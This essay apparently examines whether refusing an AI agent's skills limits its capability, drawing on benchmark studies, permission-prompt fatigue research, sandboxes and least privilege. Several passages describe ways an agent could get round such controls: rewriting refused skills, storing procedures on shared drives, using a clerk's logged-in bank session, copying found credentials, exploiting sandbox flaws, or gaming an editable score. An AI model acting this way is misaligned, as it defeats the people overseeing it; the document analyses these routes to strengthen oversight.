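An agent denied the curated skills scores 13.5 points lower if it writes its own in one pass and keeps them, or 10.9 points lower if it then discards them. With the optimised skills, it scores 4.3 points higher than with the curated ones (R = −4.3), so the refusal doesn't limit it on average. That lead is small, equal to 18 of the 415 runs for each method. Tao and colleagues also count any run with a positive score as a pass, which may include some that earned only partial credit. But optimised skills also beat curated ones by 5.3 points when the researchers switched to an older model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and by 3.6 points when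 they kept GPT-6 Luna and switched the harness to OpenCode. The optimised skills were therefore probably at least about as good as the curated ones.

The result for SkillEvolver depended more on who ran it and with which model. Zhang and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code and reached 56.9 per cent, against 43.6 with curated skills, which makes R −13.3. SkillEvolver's skills did better than the curated ones on 24 tasks, worse on 21, and the same on 38. When Tao and colleagues reran it with GPT-6 Luna, it scored 1.9 points below the curated skills.

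Tao and colleagues obtained the last 4.8 points, from 55.9 to 60.7, by having the meta agent revise the meta-skill. To score a meta-skill m, they give it several jobs, each of which is to optimise one skill. For a job q that turns a starting skill s₀ into a finished skill s₁, m earns the gain

g(m, q) = S(s₁, T) − S(s₀, T)

where S is the average score on the job's tasks, T. The meta-skill's own score is its average gain over all the jobs. While reading the transcripts of one job, the meta agent noticed that the original meta-skill had accepted two new versions in a row although the same fault remained. It added a rule that a version which only ties with its predecessor must show progress on the fault it was meant to fix. The average gain rose from 0.55 to 0.83. The next revision tied, and the meta agent applied its new rule before accepting it. Over the 83 later optimisations, the revised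 meta-skill selected 54 per cent of tied versions, where the original had selected 83 per cent.

*FreeEvolve* (2026) also found that results from real runs matter. A skill for improving other skills, learned from such results, scored 6.9 points higher on average than its starting version. In every environment tested, it also beat a version that a model had rewritten without seeing any results.

A meta-skill therefore deserves more attention than an ordinary skill from someone who uses approval to limit capability. Refusing the curated skills made a difference of 13.5 points when the agent wrote its own skills in one pass, but only 0.5 points when it used the original Skill∞ meta-skill. Approving one meta-skill may make many later refusals ineffective. To follow it, though, the agent also needs the separate software that runs the trials and returns the scores, or a substitute.

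### Where curated skills still lead

The average hides large differences between domains. The table gives Tao and colleagues' pass rates in per cent for GPT-6 Luna in Codex.

| Domain | Tasks | No skill | Curated | Optimised | Effect of refusal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 7 | 51.4 | 68.6 | 51.4 | 17.2 |
| Finance and economics | 9 | 28.9 | 37.8 | 26.7 | 11.1 |
| Natural science | 14 | 50.0 | 67.1 | 57.1 | 10.0 |
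| Office and white-collar work | 14 | 68.6 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 0.0 |
| Industrial and physical systems | 11 | 23.6 | 41.8 | 47.3 | −5.5 |
| Media and content production | 9 | 55.6 | 68.9 | 84.4 | −15.5 |
| Software engineering | 14 | 40.0 | 47.1 | 65.7 | −18.6 |
| Mathematics | 5 | 36.0 | 40.0 | 92.0 | −52.0 |

Curated skills led in cybersecurity, finance and science. In cybersecurity, the agent did no better with optimised skills than with none, and in finance it did slightly worse. But these results come from few runs. The cybersecurity gap is 24 passes against 18, out of 35 runs. The optimised skills' overall lead also depends heavily on a few tasks, because 13 of the 18 extra passes came from the five mathematics tasks. Without those tasks, R would be −1.3.

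The pattern also changed with the model and harness. In cybersecurity, curated skills led by 11.4 points with GPT-5.6 Luna but trailed by 2.9 in OpenCode. In finance, they trailed by 2.2 with GPT-5.6 Luna and led by 6.7 in OpenCode. Science was the only field where they led in all three set-ups, by 10.0, 2.8 and 1.5 points.

Zhang and colleagues found that the tasks on which human-written skills did better than agent-written ones typically involved a specialised notation or convention, which they suggest is one reason for the advantage. An agent can find out by trial that its program crashes, but it may not find out which of several working methods a profession expects unless the test or the practice material reveals it. If the aim is to limit what the agent can do, a skill on a rare convention would therefore be worth refusing.

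Averages are also a poor guide to the effect of a single refusal, and people approve or refuse skills one at a time. On 13 of the 83 tasks, the agent never passed without a skill but passed at least 40 per cent of the time with a curated one. It passed 58.5 per cent of runs on those tasks with curated skills and 29.2 per cent with optimised ones, so refusing the curated skills would have halved its success rate. On another 19 tasks, it never passed with or without curated skills but passed 30.5 per cent of runs with optimised ones. Tao and colleagues sorted the tasks by the agent's results with and without curated skills, so chance exaggerates the curated skills' advantage on the 13 tasks and their disadvantage on the 19. Even so, an agent can probably replace some refused skills completely and others only in part, and the person refusing a skill usually won't know which kind it is.

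### Practice, scores and worked answers

An agent needs to attempt a task more than once to optimise a skill for it. Zhang and colleagues used eight practice runs per skill, which cost a total of about $3.92 per task. Tao and colleagues' method used about 8.7 million input tokens per skill, most of them text that the model had already processed. Both expenses are small for a company. The harder requirement is that the agent can safely repeat the task. It can extract the fields from a copy of a PDF repeatedly, but it can't send eight versions of a claim to an insurer to see which one gets paid.

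The agent also needs a score that it can't alter. Tao and colleagues kept the scoring out of the meta agent's reach so that a higher score could come only from better skills. If an agent could edit the test, it might produce skills that scored well but worked badly, and refusing it an installed skill would still hold it back a lot. They also acknowledge that their method applies only where software can compute a score reliably. Such a score exists for making graphics processor programs run faster, but not for writing a letter of condolence. On the graphics task, the programs were on average 1.62 times as fast as the reference version with Skill∞'s skill and 1.02 times as fast with no skill.

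In these experiments, the meta agent had more than a score to work from, because the original meta-skill instructs it to read the practice tasks' tests, and their reference solutions if it needs them. In the 3D scene example, the meta agent noted that it compared the failed export with the supplied program that generated the correct answers. That program contained the rule for assigning parts to groups. An expert had already put the know-how into the practice material, and the agent turned it into a skill. So an experiment that removes people's skills but leaves their worked answers doesn't show what an agent could do without human expertise.

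The practice tasks and the test tasks are separate but closely related. Tao and colleagues optimised on material released by Zhang and colleagues, which pairs each of the 83 test tasks with a practice variant. The variants can differ from the test in their data, their format or the kind of bug to be fixed, so an agent can't pass by memorising answers. But the agent still practises on a similar version of each task it will be tested on, whereas people wrote the curated skills independently of the benchmark. There may be a smaller overlap in the revision of the meta-skill, since one of the jobs used for it involved a 3D scene, and exporting a 3D scene is one of the test tasks.

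The comparison is fair for an agent that does the same sort of job every week, because this kind of practice suits it. For a job unlike any the agent has done before, the figure for writing a skill in one pass is more relevant. The comparison also leaves out an agent that installs a curated skill and then improves it through practice. Such an agent might do better than both, in which case refusing to approve the skill would still limit what the agent could do.

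No survey shows how many deployed agents have both a safe way to practise and a trustworthy score. Programming agents often do, because software projects come with tests. The products described earlier don't set up such practice by default. For example, OpenClaw's background review can't try out what it writes, but it does learn from a real attempt, so it falls somewhere between one-pass writing and optimisation.

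An ordinary office may still hold everything an agent needs to write an equivalent skill. Suppose the insurance office keeps 500 old claims together with the forms that staff completed for them. An agent that can read this archive can fill in a blank copy of an old form, compare it field by field with the staff member's version, and revise its procedure until the two match. If the manager wants her refusal of the PDF skill to be effective, the agent's access to the archive matters at least as much as its ability to install the skill.

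### Skills learned from a stream of tasks

Most agents do one job after another and can't practise each one first. *SkillsVote* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this situation on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. The agent started with no skills and updated its library as it went. After each task, software divided the transcript into smaller pieces of work and judged whether each had succeeded and whether the result was due to a skill, the agent's own exploration or something else. Only a successful piece with a reusable discovery could change the library.

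They compared this with two fixed libraries, one of about 10,000 selected open-source skills and one of skills the system had written from past runs on a different set of tasks, Terminal-Bench Pro. Before each task, a separate agent searched the library and picked out skills that seemed relevant. The table gives the success rates in per cent.

| What the agent had | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 mini | GPT-5.5 |
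|---|---|---|---|
| No skills | 51.1 | 51.7 | 79.8 |
| Skills learned during the test | 53.7 | 52.8 | 80.7 |
| Open-source library | 54.8 | 55.7 | 78.1 |
| Skills learned from earlier tasks | 58.9 | 57.5 | 81.2 |

An agent that already had the skills from earlier tasks would have lost nothing by refusing the open-source library, since those skills scored 4.1, 1.8 and 3.1 points higher than the library. If the agent had only what it learned during the test, refusing would have lowered its score by 1.1 points with GPT-5.2 and 2.9 with GPT-5.4 mini. With GPT-5.5, the agent scored lower with the open-source skills than with no skills, so refusing them would have helped.

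These gaps are small, and the open-source library is a weaker baseline than SkillsBench's curated skills because nobody wrote or chose its contents for these tasks. The library is closer to what an agent could download for itself. The earlier tasks were also the same general kind of command-line work as the test tasks. The results therefore support the narrower conclusion that an agent with a record of similar work can match a large public library without practising on the test tasks.

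The filter on what the agent may save seems to matter. Liu, Yang and colleagues also tried turning finished runs into skills without judging which parts of a run were responsible for its outcome. Compared with having no skills, this raised GPT-5.2's score by 2.6 points, as much as their own method did, but lowered GPT-5.4 mini's by 4.1 and GPT-5.5's by 1.0.

### Working a procedure out again

Even if the manager rejects every draft, the agent may be able to work out the procedure each time, as Claude Code did when it correctly converted the 3D scene before any skill for the job existed. In that case, the agent only has to repeat work that a stored skill would have saved.

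Zhang and colleagues measured part of that saving. With a stored skill from SkillEvolver, the agent used 19 per cent fewer tokens, took 15 per cent fewer turns and finished in 24 per cent less time than it did without a skill. The comparison used different instances of the tasks, so the figures are approximate.

Storage also affects reliability, but how much depends on whether the agent can check its work and try again. The agent in the earlier example gets half of all forms right from scratch and nine in ten with a saved skill. If a program immediately checks each form, the agent can retry until the form is correct, which takes 2 tries on average without the skill and about 1.1 with it. At ten minutes a try, it can finish all 200 forms in about 67 hours without the skill or 37 with it. If it had only one try per form, it couldn't correct its mistakes.

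Refusing to let an agent store a skill comes closer to limiting what it can do at all when working out the procedure takes more trials than a single job allows. At SkillEvolver's cost, an agent that keeps its skill pays about $4 once, or two cents for each of the 200 forms. Repeating the process for every form would cost $784. Results from Tao and colleagues give an idea of what an agent would lose if it couldn't afford that. On tasks they had picked because optimisation helped, the agent passed 12.5 per cent of runs without a skill and 82.5 per cent after the meta agent had drafted up to eight versions of one. An agent that had to start each of those jobs from nothing, with only one attempt, would pass about 12.5 per cent of runs.

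## What a human reviewer can judge

Refusing a skill limits an agent only if the agent can't replace that skill, and an approval request rarely shows whether it can. Suppose the manager of the insurance office receives a request for a form-filling skill and treats it as a decision about whether the agent should be able to complete claim forms. The table lists what she would need to know and the closest information that NanoClaw, pnpm, Hermes or OpenClaw shows.

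| What she needs to know | Closest thing on screen |
|---|---|
| How many forms the agent gets right now | Nothing |
| How many it would get right with the skill | A description, or the agent's reason for asking |
| What the skill can reach | A package list, a server's address or a request for a key |
| What it makes possible alongside the agent's other skills | Nothing |
| Whether the agent could write an equivalent | Nothing |
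| Which later changes the approval covers | Usually nothing, though the documentation may explain it |

A diff lets a reviewer read every line, but the gain from a skill also depends on the agent that uses it. SkillsBench's curated skills raised Claude Opus 4.7's pass rate by seven percentage points more in Claude Code than in OpenHands. Nobody could have predicted that difference from the text. An unremarkable line can also matter a great deal, as the name of one statistical distribution did in the flood-risk task. Conversely, Li's survey of changing skill libraries cites a benchmark in which plausible skill text didn't make agents competent.

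NanoClaw's card gives a human reviewer the agent's stated reason. She can check whether the task it mentions exists, but the reason is poor evidence of what the skill will do. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated reviewer that decides whether Claude Code may take an action. This reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. When Anthropic left in those explanations and the output of the agent's tools, the reviewer did worse on a test set of actions that users hadn't authorised.

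### The time a review takes

SkillsBench gives a rough idea of how long careful review takes. Li and colleagues ran four automated checks on each submission, and a maintainer then spent at least 30 minutes on each one that passed. At that rate, a full OpenClaw queue of 50 drafts would take at least 25 hours to review. Ten agents that each produced one draft per working day would fill that queue every week.

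Those submissions also contained a task, its data and its tests, so reviewing a skill alone could take less time. A SKILL.md file at the recommended maximum of 5,000 tokens is roughly 3,750 words, which takes 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. The manager would need 12.5 hours to read fifty files of that length, not including any scripts. Many drafts will be much shorter, but the draft with the right method may be one of the short ones.

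The maintainers tested whether skills helped by comparing runs with and without them, rather than relying on reading the skills. Some tasks in the final benchmark still went worse with skills.

### Skills in combination and over time

A reviewer who approves 20 skills one at a time makes 20 decisions and may never consider any two skills together. Those skills form 190 pairs (20 × 19 / 2), so reviewing every pair at half an hour each would take 95 hours. A twenty-first skill would add 20 more pairs.

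Most pairs don't matter, since a skill for formatting invoices has little to do with one for booking trains. A pair matters when one skill produces something the other can use. In the insurance office, one skill might extract a claimant's details from letters and another might fill in forms. Together they can turn a letter into a completed form without a member of staff. The manager may have approved the first skill months before anyone proposed the second. If one pair in fifty is like this, 20 skills contain about four such pairs.

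Size alone can also affect how well a skill library works. Li's survey reports a controlled test in which an agent chose the right skill 96 to 98 per cent of the time with 16 to 32 skills, 78 per cent with 128 and 64 per cent with 256. Each of the 256 approvals might have been sensible at the time, but a reviewer who is asked only about additions has no occasion to remove skills. In another system that the survey covers, switching off the regular merging and removal of skills lowered the pass rate on a travel-planning benchmark from 35.6 to 31.1 per cent, while the library grew to 4.5 times the size.

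Approved skills also change, and an approval in pnpm carries over to each new version because pnpm records only the package's name and the line `skills: true`. If 20 approved packages each release a monthly update, their publishers can change the agent's instructions 240 times a year after only 20 approvals. Tying each approval to the exact text would prevent this, but then every corrected typo would need a new approval, which would add to the queue. Even identical text can have a new effect when the agent switches to a model that follows it better.

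### How people answer permission prompts

No published study appears to have measured how people approve skills. The closest evidence is about the prompts that coding agents show before they run a command, open a file or contact a service, and about the code that agents submit for review.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic figure was 93 per cent. These rates don't show that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97 per cent of requests if only three in a hundred were bad. To measure how carefully users review requests, a researcher has to include some that a careful person would refuse.

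Anthropic tested whether people catch dangerous commands in permission prompts, using 1,053 paid testers who knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. An automated reviewer blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

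The company published these results to support making automated review the default, and the testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Those who clicked fastest may also have been the most likely to reach their fiftieth prompt, which would exaggerate the effect of fatigue. Still, the testers caught so few obviously dangerous commands that reviewers would probably do poorly on subtler requests too.

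People did better in a smaller experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 participants supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the agent should have done. Participants who decided on each action themselves approved 40.3 per cent of the overreaching ones. A second group, helped by an automated reviewer, approved 46.1 per cent of the overreaching actions they saw.

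A third group wrote four standing rules before the day began, and approved 66.8 per cent of the overreaching actions that the rules referred back to them. That figure isn't directly comparable with the others, because the rules had already settled some cases. But among the first 94 participants, whom Yan assigned at random, the rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval did. Writing a policy in advance therefore doesn't guarantee better decisions, especially if the policy mostly refers decisions back to the person who wrote it.

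In surveys, people describe themselves as more careful than Anthropic's testers were. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent skimmed them and 20.6 per cent approved by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. About three quarters said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

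Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, asked 203 developers about seven types of agent action. Nearly two thirds often approved at least one type without close review. Developers who reviewed code carefully were almost as likely to do so (61 per cent) as the others (67 per cent). Thirty-six per cent often approved access to the internet, outside services or connected tools this way, the highest share for any type. These approvals matter for capability because a connection can give an agent more access.

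Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers review agents' actions more closely. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70 per cent often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who knew of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how much and how long people had used agents, although a survey can't show what caused it.

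Code review may be the closest comparison for skills that agents write, since Hermes also presents a skill as a set of changed lines. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that agents had submitted to open-source projects in 2025. Between the first tenth and the last tenth of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9 to 42.4 per cent and requests for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 per cent. Comments on specific lines fell by 22 per cent. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 hours in people's earlier reviews to 13.5 in their later ones, but this includes time in the queue, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent reading.

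Approval rates may have risen because the agents' code improved, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of its quality. They favour habituation, a decline in attention through repetition, because the people whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over roughly the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

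These results fit older research on automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's proposals without enough checking. Studies that Wu and colleagues review found that people monitor automation less closely when busy with other tasks, and that programmers with an AI assistant wrote less secure code but were more likely to believe it was secure. Experience can also change how people supervise without making them less attentive. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that, in an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often.

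Skill requests might get more attention than commands because they are rarer and affect more of the agent's later work. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval, and a skill resembles a plan more than it resembles a single command. But a backlog of 50 drafts begins to resemble a session of 50 prompts. Suppose the manager would refuse five of the drafts if she understood them all. She would refuse fewer than one at the catch rate in Anthropic's experiment and three at the rate for case-by-case approval in Yan's, and nobody knows which rate is closer for skills.

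### What the reviewer contributes

A person can make up for a weakness in automated review. Anthropic's automated reviewer let through 17 per cent, or about nine, of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes. Similarly, software can estimate how many forms the agent will complete correctly, but the insurance manager decides whether the agent should complete forms at all.

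A refusal also supplies information that an agent can use. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Memory to Skills*, describe a system that turns an agent's experience into skills and scores the reliability of each as

η = (successful uses + 1) / (total uses + 2)

If a user's rejection counts as one more unsuccessful use, it lowers a new skill's score more than an established one's. A new skill would fall from 0.5 to 0.33, while a skill with eight successes in nine uses would fall from 0.82 (9/11) to 0.75 (9/12). A correction or rejection can also narrow the situations in which the system applies the skill.

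The software has to record what the person refused. Salerno and colleagues recommend that permission systems distinguish rejecting one action from rejecting a whole approach. The manager might refuse a skill because its script is clumsy, in which case she would accept a better one, or because she doesn't want the agent to complete forms at all. If the system records only a rejected skill folder in both cases, the agent may reasonably propose another form-filling skill. NanoClaw's option to reject with a note lets her explain which she meant.

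Even an approval given without thought leaves a record. If the insurer later asks why completed forms changed in March, the manager can look up when the agent gained the skill and who approved it. Such records are uncommon in ordinary work with agents, since only 20 per cent of the developers in Wu and colleagues' study said they logged or audited agent actions. A record that includes the approved text would be more useful than pnpm's, which shows only that somebody once trusted a package.

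The reviewer also doesn't need to read every draft with equal care. SkillsBench's gains were concentrated in a few tasks, and many public skills add nothing. If five drafts in a queue of 50 account for most of the new capability, spending half an hour on each of those five takes two and a half hours, compared with 25 hours for the whole queue. But she needs a way to find those five without reading the other 45.

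### Requests that would help

An invented request for the form-filling skill could answer most of the manager's questions in a few lines.

```
New skill: fill-pdf-forms (written by the agent)
New ability: completes PDF claim forms and saves a copy
Test on 40 old claims: 20 correct without it, 36 correct with it
Tested with: the current model and all 12 approved skills
Can reach: the claims folder. No network, no passwords
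Approval covers: this text only. You can remove it at any time
```

The line on new abilities states the change in plain words, so the reviewer doesn't have to infer it from a script. The lines on reach and removal provide what developers asked for in Wu and colleagues' survey, where more than half of the responses about what would earn an agent more autonomy called for limits, visibility or a way to reverse its actions. If the agent wrote the disclosure, the approval request would have the same weakness as a stated reason, so a separate program should produce the test scores and the list of what the skill can reach.

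The scores would come from Li and colleagues' paired design. They have released their testing software so that others can check their own skills before using them. Including the agent's other approved skills in both conditions would test many of the combinations that nobody has time to review pair by pair. Testing forty claims in each condition would take 80 runs, which would cost about $7 at the nine cents per test that Vals AI reported for one inexpensive model.

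Forty claims are enough to detect a large change. If the results in the two conditions are independent, the 40-point gain has a margin of error of about 18 points either way. Measuring a five-point gain to within five points would take more than 700 claims in each condition. A test also covers only the work someone thought to include, so results on 40 old claims wouldn't show that the skill helps the agent with loan applications. Someone would have to repeat the test when the model changes or the agent gains new access.

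Such tests would also make it easier to grade review by risk. *Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) proposes a range from fully autonomous to human-controlled operation, depending on how much of a skill's work is covered by validators, which are scripts inside the skill that check its work against an organisation's standards without asking a person. Yahoo has used the wider framework with 87 skills, and 67 engineers surveyed there reported saving an average of 2.6 hours a week, but the survey didn't measure whether the validators caught bad skills. Grading this way gives the least human review to a powerful skill that comes with thorough checks, so someone who wants to limit capability would instead grade by what the skill changes.

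| What the scan and test find | What happens | Reviewer's time |
|---|---|---|
| No new access and no measurable gain | The software discards the skill | None |
| Better results on work the agent may already do | She looks at the scores | 5 minutes |
| Success at something the agent used to fail | She reads the skill before it takes effect | 30 minutes |
| A new account, password or outside service | She decides on the access separately | 30 minutes |

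If 50 drafts divide into groups of 30, 12, 6 and 2, the manager spends five hours on review, with one hour on the second group and four on the last two groups. Discarding the first group keeps the library small and prevents gains from adding up unnoticed when each is too small for the test to detect. But it would also lose some useful skills, which an office that mainly wants a better agent might not accept.

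Nobody has tested a system like this on skills, and a shorter queue won't help if the manager approves everything left in it. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and adding a second inspection when one person approves many submissions in a row, but they didn't test either idea. An office could also copy Anthropic's experiment and plant a few drafts that an attentive reviewer would refuse. If it planted five, a reviewer who catches 14 per cent of such drafts would miss all five almost half the time, while one who catches 60 per cent would miss them all about once in a hundred times.

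## Limits that remain when agents write their own skills

Even a reviewer who misses most bad drafts may be able to limit an agent, because a skill is mostly text and an agent needs more than text to act. An agent can write a skill for making bank transfers, for example, but it still needs the bank's permission to make one. People can also test the agent again after its skill library has grown, and neither limit requires anyone to read every skill.

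### What an agent can and can't make for itself

An agent draws on eight things besides its model and harness. It can produce some of them itself, but can get others only from a person or organisation that controls them.

| What the agent needs | Can it make its own? | Who grants it | What withholding it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Mostly | Nobody, unless write approval is on | Little, since the agent can work a procedure out again |
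| Code | Yes, but it needs somewhere to run it | Whoever configures the harness | Running scripts, so the agent does each step itself |
| Credentials | No | The service, or an account holder who shares a login | Acting under that account |
| Network reach | No | Whoever configures the sandbox or firewall | Fetching or sending anything directly |
| Connected services | It can write a connector, but can't make the service accept it | The service's operator and the user who connects it | Reading or changing records held there |
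| Computing power | No, though faster code uses less | Whoever pays for the machines and the model | Long searches and many copies at once |
| Money | No | The account holder | Buying things, including others on this list |
| Persistence between sessions | Wherever it can write | Whoever provides lasting storage | Building on earlier work |

Agents can write instructions with little effort, except where the instructions depend on facts that exist only inside an organisation. Bakal argues that more training on public text can't teach a model one company's naming rules, deployment limits or compliance requirements. An agent that lacks this information guesses and breaks a rule, and the user corrects it. Each correction takes the user's time but gives the agent one of the missing facts. A company that keeps its procedures from an agent therefore holds it back only until staff have corrected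 it often enough, or until it can read the files that contain the rules.

An agent can't invent a working credential, because the service must have a matching record. But it can find one in a settings file or an old email and copy it into a skill for later. NanoClaw's credential vault guards against this because the agent never holds a key it could copy.

Money can buy most of the other things. An agent with a company card and network access can rent computers and subscribe to services, unless a seller requires a human customer. This helps explain why *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) lists resource acquisition among the goals that are useful for almost any final goal. A spending limit therefore restricts several kinds of access at once.

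It is hard to stop an agent from keeping procedures, because it can store them anywhere it can write to and later read. If an office locks the skills folder and the memory file, the agent may still be able to use a shared drive, a draft email or a calendar entry. It can do this without hiding anything, since a note on how to submit a claim is ordinary on a shared drive. Wiping the agent's own machine each night stops it from accumulating know-how only if it can't leave notes elsewhere.

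### A refused payments skill

Suppose a company's agent reads staff receipts, checks them against the travel policy and tells a finance clerk how much to repay each person. A developer offers a skill for making the payments. It explains how to use the bank's transfer screens, match an employee to an account and avoid paying twice. The finance manager rejects it because she wants a person to make the payments.

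An agent with no bank login can still write a skill for making transfers, because banks publish help pages that explain how. It already knows the names and amounts, so it can prepare a list of payments, but it can't make them. As in the earlier example of the online shop, the limit is the missing access, which would remain even if the manager had approved the skill.

Now suppose the agent works through the browser on the clerk's computer, and the clerk logged in to the bank this morning. The bank's site left a token in the browser and treats later requests that carry it as coming from the clerk. The agent can open the bank's page and read the buttons as it would on any other site, although nobody has given it a password.

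Suppose an agent makes 80 per cent of payments correctly without a skill and would make 95 per cent correctly with it. If its manager refuses the skill, the agent makes 20 wrong payments in every 100 instead of 5. The refusal quadruples the mistakes but hardly reduces the agent's ability to move money. If the manager also tells the agent not to make payments, it may well comply, but then her instruction limits it rather than the lack of the skill.

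She has a better option if the account requires one user to prepare a payment and another to release it, as many business accounts do. She can approve the skill after giving the agent a login that can only prepare payments. The agent prepares 95 per cent of the payments correctly, and the clerk checks and releases the batch. The bank enforces the limit on its own computers, so nothing the agent writes can change it.

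A spending cap also limits losses even if nobody knows what the agent has learned. If the bank lets the agent's login pay out £500 a day and the clerk checks the statement every fifth working day, the agent can misdirect at most £2,500 before the clerk has a chance to notice, however many payments skills it has written.

The manager also has to look for less obvious ways the agent could spend money. An online shop may have saved the company's card, so an agent with access to the shop can buy things without access to the bank account. The agent could also email payment requests to the clerk, who would still make the payments but might stop checking the requests after 200 correct ones in a row.

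### Least privilege and sandboxes

The manager's handling of the bank login follows a rule in computer security called the principle of least privilege. The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set it out in 1975, and it holds that every program and user should have only the access that its job requires. The expenses agent needs to read receipts and the travel policy, and to write to one folder. The manager can work that out from the job, without predicting which skills the agent will acquire.

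A sandbox is one way to enforce the principle. *Agent Skills*, Cloudflare's documentation for developers who build agents on its network, gives an example. An agent can load a skill's instructions and read its bundled files, but it gets a tool for running the skill's scripts only if the developer also supplies a runner to execute them.

The developer then decides what the runner allows:

- A script can read the files in the agent's workspace once the developer connects the workspace to the runner, but it can't change them by default.
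- It can't use the network unless the developer turns that on.
- It can call only the tools that the developer has given to the runner.
- It stops after 30 seconds by default.

Suppose a skill for the expenses agent includes a script that adds up a week's receipts. Under the default settings, the script can read the receipts and return a total, but it can't alter them or go online to look up exchange rates or contact the bank. If the company wants live exchange rates, a developer has to give the script network access, and somebody can then ask which addresses it needs.

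In Helix, another software project, "off" means that the software replaces a script's outgoing connection with an empty value, according to its *Script Module*. This applies to scripts that run on Cloudflare's system and blocks all their outgoing traffic. A script can't get around this, however it is written, because it has no connection to use.

Cloudflare's limits apply to every script that goes through the runner, whoever wrote it. Developers can load skills from a storage area, and if they let the agent save its own skills there, those scripts would run under the same restrictions as scripts written by an expert. This avoids the gap between installed and self-written skills in Hermes and OpenClaw.

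But these settings restrict only scripts, and the agent may have other tools. A script can't write to the workspace by default, but it can return its results to the model, which may have a tool that writes them there. If the developer blocks the network for scripts but gives the agent a web browser, the agent can still send out whatever a script has read. A script that tests 1,000 combinations a second gets through 30,000 before the time limit stops it, but the agent may be able to run it again from where it left off. Limiting the total number of tests requires a budget for the whole job. Cloudflare also describes the feature as experimental, so the defaults may change.

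Know-how can sometimes lead to access, too. A sandbox is software, and software has flaws, so an agent with a good skill for finding them might discover one in its sandbox or in a service it can already contact. Limits on access therefore become less dependable as an agent gets better at breaking into systems. An administrator who relies on these limits has good reason to review skills on that subject closely, even if she lets most others through.

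### The usefulness of broad access

Some people object that broad access makes an agent worth having. An agent that can read a calendar, search for flights and pay for one can book a trip overnight. If it lacks any of those abilities, somebody has to finish the job in the morning. Users also can't predict what an agent will need, so a tight list of permissions leads to repeated requests for exceptions, which people answer badly.

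One reply is that an agent's access and its independence are separate choices. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay from Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, distinguishes agency, which depends partly on the tools an agent can use, from autonomy, which is how far its designers let it act without its user. An agent that has only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has low agency and high autonomy. An agent that has many tools but stops to consult its user has more agency and less autonomy. The essay describes five roles for the user, ranging from an operator who directs the work to a collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The travel agent could have all its tools and still leave the purchase to its user.

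This is a good answer to the objection when only a few steps in a job have serious consequences. The expenses agent can read, check and calculate all week, and the clerk can spend ten minutes on Friday releasing the payments. It works less well when most steps matter. For example, an agent that shuts down compromised computers at three in the morning is much less useful if it has to wake somebody before each shutdown. A company may reasonably give that agent broad access and limit the damage by capping how many machines it can shut down in an hour.

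Access also tends to grow because people grant it for one task and forget to withdraw it. If an agent gains one connection a month and nobody removes any, it has 24 after two years. If each connection expires after three months unless renewed, the agent has three, plus any older ones that somebody renewed. Expiry still lets the agent get access when needed, so it avoids much of the objection that limits make agents less useful.

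### Re-testing after release

Limits on access don't stop an agent from getting better at using the access it has, so someone has to test it again. AI developers have included retesting rules in their safety frameworks, the policies in which they commit to test their models for dangerous capabilities. The October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a new comprehensive assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and other methods of drawing out a model's abilities had accumulated. Anthropic measured this in calendar time because it had no better way to estimate the effect. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 covered agentic systems that substantially advanced the frontier of capability, and significant changes in how the company deployed an existing model. Companies revise these policies often, so the current wording may differ.

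The European Union's AI Act ties re-testing to changes in a product. Its strictest rules cover high-risk systems, which include AI used in areas such as hiring, education and law enforcement, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. The provider, usually the company that puts the system on the market, must first complete a conformity assessment, which shows that the system meets requirements such as those on accuracy, risk management and human oversight.

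Under the European Commission's *Article 43*, a system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, even if it stays with the same user. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) describes a substantial modification as a change made after release that was not foreseen or planned for in the original assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider had it assessed.

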